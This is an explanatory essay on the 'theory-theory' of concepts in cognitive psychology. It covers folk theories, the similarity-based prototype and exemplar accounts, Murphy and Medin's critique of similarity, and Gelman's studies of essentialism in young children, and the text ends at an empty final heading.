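# Folk theories and causal explanation in human concepts, and what they imply for machine understanding

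## What does it mean to say that concepts are folk theories?

A folk theory, or intuitive theory, is a set of implicit, everyday causal beliefs about a domain such as living things, minds or physical objects. People form these theories largely without instruction, and often without noticing that they hold them. Since the 1980s, a number of psychologists and philosophers have argued that ordinary concepts, even ones as plain as "bird" or "illness", depend on such theories. This view is known as the "theory-theory" of concepts, though "the theory account" is a less awkward name.

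Most adults can list the features of birds: feathers, wings, a beak, eggs, nests, song. They also know things that fit badly into a list, such as that a bird with a broken wing stays on the ground because the wing is broken, that robins' eggs hatch into robins, and that a wooden decoy will never get hungry, however well it is painted. These are beliefs about causes. They let a person work out why the robins have left the garden, predict that seed would bring them back, and put out the seed. Bedny makes the same point about dogs in a dissenting note to *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary that draws on several disciplines. Even young children know that dogs have fur and tails, but also that they come from other dogs, eat, breathe and grow, unlike chairs and rocks.

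### Concepts, prototypes and exemplars

A concept is a mental representation that a person uses to classify things and reason about them. A category is the set of things in the world that a concept picks out. The concept "bird", for example, is in a person's head, and its category is the set of actual birds, including penguins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) also lists memory, learning and decision-making among the processes that rely on concepts. Some philosophers instead identify concepts with abilities, or with abstract meanings that exist whether or not anyone thinks them, but most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, and the debate over folk theories is mostly based on that view.

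The oldest account holds that a concept is a mental representation of a definition. To have the concept "bachelor" is to represent the conditions "unmarried" and "man", and to classify someone as a bachelor is to check both. Few everyday concepts can be defined this way. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators developed an alternative, prototype theory, which dominated the field by the end of the decade. A prototype is a summary of the features typical of a category. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes it, a person sees many trees and, without trying to, averages their qualities into a list that gives the most common features the most weight. The person then classifies a new object by adding up the weights of the features that the object shares with the prototype. Unlike definitions, prototypes can explain why penguins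 and flamingos strike people as poor examples of birds.

An exemplar is a memory of one particular member of a category. Exemplar accounts replace the summary with these memories. A person decides that the thing on the fence is a bird because it resembles a particular pigeon and a particular blackbird they remember. The philosopher Edouard Machery counts prototype, exemplar and theory accounts among the current contenders, along with a "neo-empiricist" account, which holds that using a concept means re-running perceptual experience. He concludes that none of them explains all the known phenomena.

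### The thesis

In "Concepts and Folk Theories" (*Annual Review of Anthropology*, Volume 40, 2011), the developmental psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare propose to approach the contents of the mind through the intuitive causal theories that people build "to explain, interpret, and intervene in the world around them", such as theories of mind, biology and physics. They also claim that these theories structure, constrain and guide the development of human cognition. On this view, a child's folk theory is a product of learning that also affects what the child learns next.

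"Intervene" is the most demanding word in that formula, because acting on the world with any confidence requires knowing which way causation runs. A prototype can support a good deal of prediction. Somebody who has noticed that nests and eggs go together can see a nest and expect eggs. But they can't work out from the association alone what would happen if a person built a nest and put it in a tree, because it doesn't specify whether nests produce eggs or birds that are about to lay produce nests.

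### What makes a set of beliefs a theory

The claim that concepts are folk theories depends on what "theory" means, and for years the people who used the word did not define it precisely. Frank Keil, a psychologist who helped to found the approach, wrote in 1989 that saying what makes theories distinctive was "the single most important problem for future research". The fullest answer came from Gopnik and Meltzoff's *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997), which argues that infants and young children learn about the world as scientists do, by forming theories and revising them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the book's conditions for being a theory concern how it is structured, what it does for the person who holds it and how it changes.

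Four conditions concern how a theory is built. One is that a theory is abstract, meaning that it uses different terms from those people would use to state the evidence for it. A four-year-old can see a runny nose and hear a cough, but cannot see germs. Yet even preschool children hold germs responsible for illness, according to the research that *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* (2022) reviews.

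A theory is also coherent, meaning that its parts bear on one another. The entry on intuitive theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two sets of beliefs a person might have about dogs. The beliefs that dogs chase squirrels, lick faces and chew bones are just a list, and the person could drop any one of them without affecting the others. Believing that dogs are predators, descend from wolves and got their present character from domestication is the beginning of a theory, because dogs' history explains why they behave as they do.

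A folk theory is also causal, though it does not have to be true. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* reports that adults and children in Hong Kong commonly blame colds and flu on cold air, getting soaked in the rain or eating too much deep-fried food. These are poor medical explanations, but they still form a causal theory because people can use them to explain why they caught a cold and to decide what to avoid next time.

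The last structural condition is that a theory commits its holder to the existence of certain things. Someone who explains that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain treats the belief as a real thing with real effects, and will add that without it Anna would have left the umbrella at home. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the condition, the things a theory posits must correspond to real kinds. Read strictly, this would disqualify any theory about something that turns out not to exist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science requires only that the theory assume such things exist, as chemists once did with phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning objects. The weaker version must be the right one for folk theories, because most of them would fail the stricter one.

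Gopnik and Meltzoff hold that a theory must support prediction, interpretation and explanation. The predictions have to reach beyond the cases that gave rise to the theory. A girl who has kept a dog but never seen a lizard will expect a neighbour's new lizard to need food, grow and eventually die. Interpretation means that the theory affects what a person takes the evidence to be. When a newborn cries, a father who thinks newborns have needs but no plans will hear hunger, while a grandmother who thinks they can plan may hear a bid for attention. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025) suggests more generally that adults who care for children probably rely on intuitive theories of how minds develop to predict, explain and respond to what children do. An explanation has to give a causal account of how something comes about. A person who understands a mousetrap can say that the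 mouse's weight on the plate releases a rod, which releases a bar that a spring drives down.

Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, restate the list and put more weight on two further uses: working out what could have happened in the past and what would happen if one intervened in a new way. *Constructing causal stories* (2026) reports three experiments that tested whether people organise what they know in this causal way or simply learn which features of a situation go with which outcome. Participants' false memories, wrong predictions and generalisations to new situations all fitted the causal hypothesis better. The errors are especially informative because a person who had only stored the features should have made different ones. The experiments show that people build causal models of what they experience, which is a good part of what the theory account needs.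 One could accept this and still doubt that the concept "bird" is itself built from such models.

The dynamic conditions describe how a theory changes as evidence accumulates. The person who holds it first dismisses counterevidence as noise, then patches the theory to accommodate it, and finally replaces the theory when the patches become too many and too awkward. A man might believe, for example, that plants wilt because they lack water. His fern wilts, he waters it, and it wilts further. He blames a hot week. When the weather cools and the fern is no better, he decides that ferns must need unusually large amounts of water, and waters it twice a day. When the fern is nearly dead, he finally takes it out of the pot, finds the roots rotten, and concludes that roots need air as well as water. After that, he looks at all his other plants differently too. Gopnik and Wellman think that children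 seldom switch from one hypothesis to another all at once, and instead shift their confidence gradually among several, passing through intermediate ideas.

Gopnik and Wellman acknowledge that this list of conditions left unclear what form a theory takes in the mind and how the mind revises it, and they call this vagueness central. The comparison with science helped less than it seemed to, because nobody could say precisely how theories change in science either.

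### Physics, psychology, biology

Each folk theory covers a limited domain, and what counts as a cause differs between domains. Suppose a boy falls down the stairs. We could say he fell because he stepped on a toy car and it rolled, because he wanted to reach the ice cream before his sister, or because he had a fever and was dizzy. All three explanations may be true, and most adults move between them easily.

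Folk physics is about solid objects that push and support one another. In studies from the early 1980s, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues found that people without physics training seemed to think a moving object contains a force that gradually runs down. Newton would instead look for forces acting on the object from outside. Folk psychology is about beliefs, desires and feelings, and people apply it freely. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of simple geometric figures moving around, and the adults saw chasing and fear.

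In folk biology the causes include feeding, growth, infection and descent from parents. They also include a hidden nature that people believe members of a kind, such as tigers, have beneath their surface appearance. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, calls this belief essentialism. *Biology, Society, or Choice* (2023) contrasts this way of thinking with folk psychology, in which people keep track of states that come and go rather than posit something fixed and typical of the kind. That may be why people draw different conclusions about whether someone's behaviour could change depending on whether they hear a biological or a psychological explanation of it.

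The borders are less settled than the three labels suggest. In research published in 1985, the psychologist Susan Carey found that the youngest children she studied, aged about four, understood eating and breathing mainly as things that people do, and explained them by people's needs, wishes and customs. These children seemed to explain biological processes psychologically, and something more like an adult's understanding of biology emerged only by about the age of eleven. Other researchers, including Gelman, think preschool children understand more biology than that. When Elizabeth Lynch and Douglas Medin compared adults' explanations of disease in North America, nurses and college students tended to keep mind and body separate, while energy healers saw many interactions between the two. *Perspectives on culture and concepts* (2015) reviews work of this kind and concludes that it complicates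 any simple claim that people everywhere organise concepts in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about how small a domain can be. Some reserve the word for a few basic divisions of reality, such as physical objects, living kinds and mental states, while others have described intuitive theories of contagion, school performance and the stacking of blocks. The choice matters because a theory of a very narrow domain is hard to tell apart from a single concept.

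### Concepts in theories, and concepts as theories

The claim that concepts are folk theories can mean at least two things. One is that concepts are parts of theories. A person's theory of birds consists of beliefs, such as the belief that birds hatch from eggs, and the concepts "bird" and "egg" are components of that belief roughly as words are components of a sentence. Few people have reason to object to this weak claim, because if people have folk theories at all, some of their concepts must occur in them.

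Carey made the claim stronger. She held that concepts "must be identified by the roles they play in theories", so that what makes a concept the one it is, and not some other, is its connections to the rest of the theory. This has consequences. Chemists once took atoms to be the smallest, indivisible units of matter and later came to think that atoms have parts. If the concept "atom" is whatever plays a certain role in the theory, then a change as large as that may have left them with a new concept under the old word. (It also raises the worry, which philosophers call holism, that any change of belief might do the same.)

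The other claim is that a concept is itself a small theory. Keil wrote that most concepts are "partial theories themselves" because they contain explanations of how their own parts fit together and where they come from. The concept "bird" would then include the beliefs about eggs, wings and hunger. This view is attractive because it puts explanatory knowledge where people seem to use it. But if concepts are what beliefs are made of, and a theory is made of beliefs, then a concept is a component of a theory and cannot also be a theory. Anyone who wants concepts to be theories therefore needs another account of what beliefs are made of.

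Psychologists have not always made clear whether they mean that causal knowledge is part of a concept or only connected to it, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experimental evidence does not generally distinguish the two claims. An experiment can show that a child uses causal knowledge to decide what is a bird, but behaviour alone is weak evidence of whether that knowledge is part of the child's concept.

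### Where the idea came from

The name "theory-theory" comes from the philosopher Adam Morton, who used it in 1980 only for the proposal that people understand one another through a kind of theory, which predicts and explains behaviour in terms of beliefs, intentions, emotions and character traits. Heider had already described a "naive psychology" in 1958, and David Premack and Guy Woodruff had asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Further motives for extending the idea from minds to concepts in general came from Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin's 1985 argument that similarity is not enough to hold a concept together, from the study of children, and from the history of science.

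Researchers who studied children were reacting against Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that thought develops through a fixed series of stages. Rochel Gelman's *Cognitive Development* gives the usual ages: sensorimotor until two, preoperational until five or six, concrete operational until ten or eleven, and formal operational from about twelve. A preoperational child fails to "conserve" quantity and will say, for instance, that there is more water after someone pours it into a taller, thinner glass. Piaget and, in a different way, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky concluded that young children can only judge things by how they look and cannot yet reason abstractly about causes.

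Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016) point out that when Piaget studied children's ideas of matter, he distinguished explanations based on changes in those particular ideas from explanations based on general stages. They judge that later research has failed to support his further hypothesis that a child's stage limits what the child's concepts can contain. Once that hypothesis was in doubt, researchers could suppose that a four-year-old might have real, if mistaken, theories of some subjects while knowing almost nothing about others.

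The model for how such theories might change came from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn described long periods in which scientists apply an established theory, interrupted by upheavals in which they abandon it because no reasonable repair can account for the counterevidence. He also held that a theory's central terms can change their meaning during an upheaval. Physicists since Einstein, for example, have to say whether they mean rest mass or relativistic mass, and what earlier physicists simply called "mass" does not translate cleanly into either. Carey applied this idea to childhood, arguing that children sometimes split one concept into two or merge two into one, and end up with ideas they could not have expressed in their earlier terms. If she is right, a five-year-old and a parent who agree that a worm is an animal may mean somewhat different things by "animal".

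## Why is similarity not enough to explain concepts?

Prototype and exemplar accounts both explain classification by similarity. Similarity already explained a great deal when psychologists turned to folk theories in the 1980s, and it still does.

### What similarity explains

In 1975 Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that people readily rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and that the ratings closely follow how many characteristic features each member has. Similarity also helps explain why people confirm that a finch is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is one. In a common account, which Medin and Rips describe in *Concepts and Categories*, what people know about finches overlaps more with what they know about birds.

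The same idea explains why people tend to say "bird" when they could say "animal" or "canary". Birds are a lot like one another and not much like fish, so a category of that breadth includes many similar things and few dissimilar ones. Adults prefer to use such categories when naming objects and are fastest at sorting things into them, and children learn them first.

None of this seems to require causal beliefs. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots, which nobody has a folk theory about. Each pattern was a distortion of a prototype that the learners weren't shown during training. They later classified the prototypes accurately too.

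### Murphy and Medin's argument

In "The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence" (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity alone cannot explain concepts. They started from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Neither can hear, and a person can drop either of them. If every shared feature counted equally, a plum would be about as similar to a lawnmower as to a cherry. So something besides similarity must determine which features matter and how much.

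Formal models of similarity have the same gap. In the exemplar models that Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, the distance between two things is a weighted sum of their differences:

distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is how far apart the two things are on one dimension, such as looks, and w₁ is the share of attention a person gives to that dimension. The greater the distance, the lower the similarity. Suppose a wooden decoy differs from a real duck by 0.1 in looks and 1 in material, and from a wooden chair by 1 in looks and 0 in material. With 90% of the weight on looks, the decoy is 0.19 away from the duck and 0.9 away from the chair. With 90% on material, the distances are 0.91 and 0.1, so the decoy is now far more similar to the chair. The formula allows either set of weights and doesn't explain where they come from.

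One explanation for why people give some features more weight than others when they judge similarity is that they are born doing so. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that children start with an innate sense of similarity, based on what they perceive, and only later build theories on top of it. Keil, who called this proposal "Original Sim", thought that even young children's concepts go beyond it. An innate sense could explain why a baby groups red balls with other red balls, but it can't be the whole explanation for adults, who change the weights to suit the occasion. Thibaut and Dupont (1997) point out in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* that someone comparing a dog and a pig as farm animals will not use the same features as someone comparing them as food.

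Murphy and Medin next challenged the idea that correlations between features hold a category together. Rosch had observed that features come in clusters. For example, animals with feathers tend to nest in trees, and animals with gills live in water. But a correlation doesn't explain why the features go together, and people usually have some idea why. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sports cars' big engines explain their noise, their shape and engines help explain their speed, and their speed and looks explain their price. Things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower also have something in common, but nothing about one of them explains anything about the others.

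There are also far too many correlations for anyone to notice them all, and people's expectations affect which ones they notice. In the 1960s Loren and Jean Chapman showed students drawings of people, each paired at random with symptoms of the patient who had supposedly drawn it. The students reported that suspicious patients drew odd eyes. The materials contained no such correlation, but it fitted what the students already believed about eyes and suspicion.

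Murphy and Medin proposed that people's background theories determine which features matter and how those features are connected. In their best-known example, a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, and the other guests conclude that he is drunk. Probably none of them has "jumps into pools fully dressed" stored as a feature of drunk people. They believe that alcohol impairs judgement, so drunkenness would explain what he did. If he had jumped in to rescue a child, nobody would have thought he was drunk. A doctor reasons in much the same way when she diagnoses the disease that would best explain a patient's symptoms, rather than the one whose textbook description matches the most symptoms.

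A defender of similarity could reply that "acts foolishly" is a typical feature of drunk people, and that jumping into a pool is one way to do that. This is true, but to see the jump as foolish, rather than as brave or part of a bet, the guests already need to know a good deal about pools, clothes and why people do things.

The argument shows that something must determine how much each feature counts toward similarity. It doesn't show that this must always be a theory, or that people who have a theory stop using similarity.

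### Learning categories that make sense

If people use background knowledge to form concepts, they should find a category easier to learn when its features make sense together. Experimenters usually test this by showing adults one description at a time. The learner guesses which of two categories it belongs to, hears whether the guess was right, and repeats the whole set until the errors stop or become rare. Each pass is called a block. In 1986 William Wattenmaker and colleagues used descriptions of people's behaviour. In one version, the typical features of a category all suggested a single trait, such as honesty. For example, one person returned a wallet he had found in the park and admitted to a neighbour that he had broken the neighbour's rake. Participants learned these categories in 8.8 blocks on average, compared with 13.7 when the features had no trait in common.

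People learn a category more easily when they can see how its features fit together. To test whether this is only because vivid, meaningful descriptions are easier to remember, Murphy and Allopenna (1994), in *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning*, compared categories with meaningless features, categories with meaningful but unconnected features, and categories whose features were connected by common knowledge. The connected categories were easier to learn, while meaning on its own made little difference. Taking all the features from the same domain did not help either if they were otherwise unrelated.

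Murphy and Allopenna also found that people who had learned the connected categories did not judge frequent features to be more typical than less frequent ones. This is hard for prototype theory to explain, because prototypes favour common features. The learners seem to have remembered what sort of thing the category was and paid little attention to how often each feature appeared.

In these categories, knowledge connected all or most of the features. In real categories, it often leaves features unexplained. Most people can say why a robin has wings, but not why it has a red breast. Kaplan and Murphy (1997), in *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way in Category Learning*, therefore tested categories in which knowledge connected only one feature of each member. They taught 24 adults two categories of vehicle, each with six members. Most of the features were details such as two doors or vinyl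 seat covers, which no theme connects. Each vehicle also had one feature that no other vehicle had, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safari". For half the participants, one category contained all the arctic features and the other all the tropical ones. For the other half, each category mixed the two themes. Participants had to see several vehicles to work out a theme, but they still learned the themed categories in 4.1 blocks on average, compared with 9.7 for the mixed ones. In follow-up experiments, the advantage was already present after the first block.

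In *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge*, Kaplan and Murphy (2000) report further experiments in which each item had one theme-related feature and five unrelated ones. People who benefited from the theme also learned the unrelated features. This is evidence against the natural guess from Murphy and Medin's argument, that a theme helps by directing attention to the features that fit it and away from the rest. If theories select features, they don't do it by making people ignore the other features.

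These experiments are strong evidence that prior knowledge matters, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is a theory. A learner who associated glaciers with Norway, but had no beliefs about what causes what, would also find the arctic vehicles easy. Evan Heit and Lewis Bott taught people to distinguish two kinds of building without telling them that one kind was churches and the other offices. Learners who had seen features such as "lit by candles" could correctly classify other church-like features that were not in the training, presumably because they had recognised a church. This could equally be described as noticing that the new category resembled an old one. Experiments that teach people which features cause which are a more direct test, and in many of them people give causes more weight than effects.

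### The pizza and the quarter

If people classify by similarity, they should put a thing in whichever category they find it more similar to. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips reported cases in which they did not. He asked people to estimate the diameters of a US quarter and the smallest pizza, which came to about one inch and five inches. He then told them about a round object halfway between, three inches across, without describing it further. Of the people asked to classify the object, 63% called it a pizza, but of those asked which it was more similar to, 69% chose the quarter.

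Both answers are sensible. The object is two inches wider than a quarter, but nearly all pizzas differ from it by more than that, so it is generally closer in size to quarters. But the law fixes the size of a quarter, while anyone can make a small pizza, so the object is more likely to be a pizza. Rips also described an imaginary creature that started out like a bird, until toxic chemicals gave it the body of an insect. People tended to judge it more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird. He concluded that people do not base classification on similarity.

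The pizza result has turned out to be less sturdy than its fame suggests. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to reproduce it in 1994, and Thibaut and Dupont report their figures. With Rips's bare descriptions, 67% put the object in the category that allows more variation, such as pizzas, but the similarity judgments split evenly. The two kinds of judgment still differed, though similarity no longer favoured the quarter. Then Smith and Sloman added one typical feature of the category with the fixed size, so that the object was now silver-coloured as well. This time 77% classified it as a quarter and 74% found it more similar to a quarter, and the difference between the tasks was gone. Since a quarter still can't be three inches wide, most of these people must have let the colour outweigh a rule that they knew. (A silver pizza is an odd thing to imagine, as Thibaut and Dupont note, and that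 may have affected the answers.)

Thibaut and Dupont separated categorization from similarity much more clearly, using meaningless shapes. They taught 22 students in Liège two categories of shapes with four "legs", which were grouped as one and then three in one category and as two and two in the other. The shapes also had an eye-catching top, which looked like a mushroom in many members of one category and was angular in many members of the other. The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. When each kind of top had appeared in only one category during training, 10 of 11 students classified nearly all of these shapes by the legs while judging them more similar to the category that matched the top. When each top had also appeared once in the other category, only 2 of the other 11 students did so.

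This result supports Rips's observation but undermines the lesson he drew from it. The students had no theory of why the legs were grouped as they were. They had learned from feedback that the legs determined membership, yet their judgments of similarity and membership diverged completely. Thibaut and Dupont think one process produces both judgments, using different features or different weights for each. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, likewise argue that a single exemplar model can account for many results that seemed to require separate rules. So a gap between similarity and membership shows that overall likeness doesn't decide membership, but it doesn't establish that people are using a theory. Anyone who explains the gap by different weights still has to explain how people arrive at them. The students in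 Liège did so through feedback, while people judging the three-inch disc used their knowledge about coins.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others have objected that similarity between whole objects depends on their sharing identical features, in which case a prototype might just be a complicated rule that people can't put into words. Hampton replies in *Similarity and Categorization* that features such as redness and size come in degrees, so two things can be partly alike in a single feature. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why redness matters for tomatoes and not for cars.

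### What is supposed to hold a concept together?

Murphy and Medin described theories as the glue that makes concepts coherent. In "What Is Conceptual Glue?" (1999), the philosopher Eric Margolis objected that this use of "coherence" conflates at least four questions: what makes a concept useful and informative, what makes it refer to the things it does, what makes a set of objects a single category, and why concepts combine as they do. He argued that, for each question, either there is no general answer or the comparison with theories does little to help find one.

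Much of this criticism is fair, as the case of usefulness shows. In an example from Medin and Rips, someone packing for a night's fishing may form the concept "things to bring", which covers a rod, mosquito repellent and a flashlight. No theory connects repellent to rods, but the concept is very useful that evening because it serves the person's goal. Goals vary too much for a single account of usefulness to cover them all.

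Folk theories are even worse at explaining what concepts refer to. People who wrongly think that cold air causes colds are still thinking about colds, so the concept's tie to the illness can't depend on the theory being true. Otters are presumably a single category because of their common ancestry, which they had long before anyone held a theory about them. A belief may explain why someone groups otters together, but it doesn't make them a kind.

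Background knowledge seems more useful for understanding combinations of concepts. Medin and Rips invent the phrase "trout flashlight", which a reader who has just been thinking about night fishing will take to mean a flashlight for catching trout rather than one with a picture of a trout on it. This example shows only that people use what they know to interpret a new phrase, and it doesn't provide a general account of how concepts combine.

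So Murphy and Medin's argument gives no reason to think that a concept must contain a theory to be a concept. Their psychological claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the word "coherence". People learn categories faster when they can see how the features fit together, and they use what they know to decide which similarities matter. Researchers still disagree about whether that knowledge has to be a theory. Vladimir Sloutsky explains many of children's inferences by similarity, and Rogers and McClelland (2003) try to explain coherence with neural networks.

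## Do young children look past appearances to hidden causes?

Unlike four-year-olds, adults have had years to pick up the knowledge they use to classify things, some of it in biology lessons. If four-year-olds also expect animals and substances to have hidden causes, then causal beliefs can't just be something that schooling adds to concepts based on similarity.

Some good evidence supports Piaget's view that young children go by how things look. *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) cites Barbara Tversky's finding that four-year-olds tend to match a fire engine with a red apple rather than with a car. But Susan Gelman and others have argued since the 1980s that children of the same age also believe in something nobody can see.

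### A belief in an unknown essence

Psychological essentialism, the belief in a hidden nature, is partly a belief about causes. Someone who thinks this way about tigers believes that every tiger has something inside it that makes it a tiger, produces its stripes and roar, and would still be there if its fur were dyed black. Essentialism describes how people think, but it is wrong as biology. Gelman points out that no inherent property is identical in all members of a species, and that the boundaries between species depend on which populations interbreed.

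In 1989 Medin and Andrew Ortony suggested that people's concepts contain a "placeholder" for the essence. A person can be sure that tigers have an essence without knowing what it is. Many adults would fill the gap with "DNA", though few of them could say how DNA makes a stripe. A child may have nothing to fill it with. Even so, the placeholder isn't completely empty, because people take the essence to be internal, inherent and causally powerful. (In a causal graph it would be a common cause, with arrows to the stripes, the roar and the rest.)

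The idea of a placeholder makes the theory account more plausible for children, who can hardly have a theory of genetics. It also makes essentialism difficult to test, because children can't be expected to name the essence. Gelman compares the problem to that of astronomers, who infer planets around distant stars from the planets' gravitational effects. Researchers instead look for judgments that would make little sense unless the child assumed something lay beneath the surface.

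### The blackbird and the bat

Gelman and Ellen Markman studied what people expect of natural kinds, which are categories of things found in nature, such as birds or gold. They first showed 20 Stanford undergraduates pictures of a flamingo, a bat and a blackbird that looked more like the bat. The students read that the flamingo's heart had only a right aortic arch and the bat's had only a left one, then said which arch they thought the blackbird's heart had. Across 20 sets of pictures like this, they chose the property of the animal or object with the same category name (in this case "bird") 86% of the time.

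The children were all four years old and answered questions about simpler properties. In one set, they saw a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called the shark a fish and had the child repeat the names. She then explained that the first fish stayed underwater to breathe while the dolphin popped up above the water, and asked how the shark breathed. Nineteen children answered 20 such questions and based their answers on the name 68% of the time. Seven of them did so consistently, and none consistently relied on appearance. In a second group, the experimenter called the shark a dolphin, so that name and appearance agreed, and the children were right 88% of the time. Children who heard only the final question scored 53%, close to chance, so they can't have known the answers beforehand.

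To test whether the children were only matching words, Gelman and Markman gave another group different names for things of the same kind, such as "rabbit" and "bunny" or "rose" and "flower". These children still chose by category 63% of the time. Other children watched the experimenter put coloured dots on two of the pictures and then picked a dot for the third, a decision for which the category is irrelevant. They matched the category 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. Gelman and Markman conclude that children rely on names only when names matter. The difference between 63% and 57% is consistent with this, but it is small, and each group had only 16 children.

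Questions about properties that depend on appearance gave a clearer result. A new group heard that the tropical fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin 100 pounds, and had to work out the weight of the shark. The children chose by name on only 49% of such questions. Individual children differed a great deal, though. Of the 20, four consistently chose by looks and four by name, and some insisted that a large fish weighs the same as a little one because both are fish.

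Many four-year-olds expect things with the same name to share properties that they can't see. This inference from category membership doesn't require any belief about causes, because a child might only have noticed that things with the same name tend to be alike. Gelman and Markman mention this possibility. They also tested only natural kinds, and they report that in other research by Gelman, preschoolers did not consistently distinguish natural kinds from artifacts, such as chairs, when making inferences. A child who reasons about chairs and tigers in the same way is probably not thinking about essences.

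### Is a name just another similarity?

Sloutsky and his colleagues doubt that the children in these experiments were thinking about categories. In their view, hearing the same word for two things makes the things seem more alike, much as seeing the same colour on both would. The distance formula from exemplar models shows how this might work. Suppose the blackbird differs from the bat by 0.3 in looks and 1 in name, and from the flamingo by 0.8 in looks and 0 in name. A child who gives 20% of her attention to names will find the blackbird closer to the bat (0.44) than to the flamingo (0.64), and will expect it to have the bat's properties. If she gives half her attention to names, the distances become 0.65 and 0.4, and she will expect it to have the flamingo's properties, even if she has no beliefs about birds.

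An account like this easily explains why children did better when name and appearance agreed. It explains "rabbit" and "bunny" less easily, because the words sound nothing alike, though most children have heard both used for the same animal and one may remind them of the other. The questions about weight are harder to explain, because the children must have paid less attention to names when they thought about weight than when they thought about breathing, and the sound of the words doesn't explain why.

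Sloutsky's group later separated names from looks more thoroughly. As Gelman describes the experiments, the researchers taught children two made-up categories, ziblets and flurps. The ratio of buttons to fingers determined whether something was a ziblet, and a ziblet could look just like a flurp. The researchers then asked children to make inferences without telling them the names, so children could use the category only if they worked it out from the buttons and fingers. Children were much more likely to go by overall similarity than by category.

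Gelman replies that ziblets are very unlike birds or gold, and that comparing ratios is a strange and demanding task for a small child. In experiments she and Natalie Davidson published in 2013, the categories were clearly distinct, a single feature indicated which one a thing belonged to, and children consistently used category membership. Her reply seems fair, since failure to use a difficult rule is weak evidence of how children think about tigers. But a similarity theorist would also expect children to notice one conspicuous feature more readily than a ratio, and to give it more weight.

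*Perceptual to category transition*, a study of children's inductive reasoning, reports evidence that young children are biased toward categories and evidence that they are biased toward appearances, and concludes that the conflict cannot be resolved at present. That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from experiments of this type. Gelman no longer treats the two as rivals and thinks that children use similarity and conceptual knowledge together. Asking children what would happen if somebody changed something is a more useful way to find out whether they believe in hidden causes.

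### Insides, upbringing and seeds

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, first tested whether children understand that insides and outsides can differ. Three- and four-year-olds saw sets of pictures such as a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, and had to say whether the piggy bank or the cow looked more like the pig, and which of them had the same kind of insides as the pig. Three-year-olds got about 7 of 12 answers right, a little better than chance, and four-year-olds got nearly 9. The children often had no idea what the insides were. Their answers included little balloons inside a balloon and tiny bowls inside a soup bowl. They seem to have known that things have distinctive insides before they knew what those insides were, as one would expect of a placeholder.

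Gelman and Wellman asked 31 four- and five-year-olds to imagine removing parts of familiar things. For example, they asked whether a dog would still be a dog, and could still bark and eat dog food, if somebody took out its blood and bones, or took off its fur instead. For things whose insides matter, such as dogs, eggs and cars, the children said in 92% of cases that the thing could no longer do what it normally does after losing its insides, compared with 29% after losing its outside. They said that it was no longer the same kind of thing in 72% of cases after it lost its insides and 35% after it lost its outside. For containers such as a jar of jam, they mostly thought that neither change mattered.

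These children were predicting the effects of an imagined intervention, so their answers about barking and eating are evidence of causal belief. The answers are weaker evidence of essentialism, because children answered similarly about cars, pencils and books, and taking the pages out of a book ruins it whether or not books have essences. The comparison was also uneven, because Gelman and Wellman deliberately removed only the thinnest outer layer, such as fur or paint, and a dog without fur has lost much less than a dog without blood and bones.

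In their best-known experiment, 25 children, most of them four, heard about baby animals that grew up among another species. One was Edith, a cow. Pigs raised her on a farm from just after her birth, and she never saw another cow. The picture of the newborn Edith didn't show her tail. The experimenter asked whether the grown-up Edith had a straight tail or a curly one, and whether she said "moo" or "oink". The children chose the answer that fitted the animal's own species 67% of the time for physical features such as tails, and even more often for behaviour.

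The children might have been reporting only what they associated with the word "cow". Gelman and Wellman therefore asked 12 other children what the animals were like as babies. These children thought the babies already had the physical features 40% of the time, so the first group seem to have been predicting that some features would develop later. This rules out the simplest kind of association, but a child could again have been reasoning from Edith's category, expecting her to have a straight tail because grown-up cows do. The answers do show that most children did not expect living with pigs to produce a curly tail, but they don't show that the children had a different cause in mind.

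An experiment with seeds avoids much of this difficulty, because the experimenter never named the kind of seed. She told the children, for example, that a girl had taken a seed out of a watermelon and planted it in a cornfield, then asked what came up. Children with an average age of just over five predicted the plant the seed came from on 6 of 7 questions. The twelve younger children averaged about 4, but they weren't guessing. Seven were right on at least six questions, and five were wrong on at least six. Gelman and Wellman suspect that those five had not yet learned that seeds grow into plants and may have thought, for instance, that seeds were plant food.

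The seed experiment is probably the paper's best evidence that children believe in hidden causes, since the seed looks nothing like the plant and only its origin explains what grows. It isn't conclusive, because mentioning a watermelon may suggest "watermelon" as the answer. Gelman and Wellman say their data are not a direct test of essentialism.

### Turning a raccoon into a skunk

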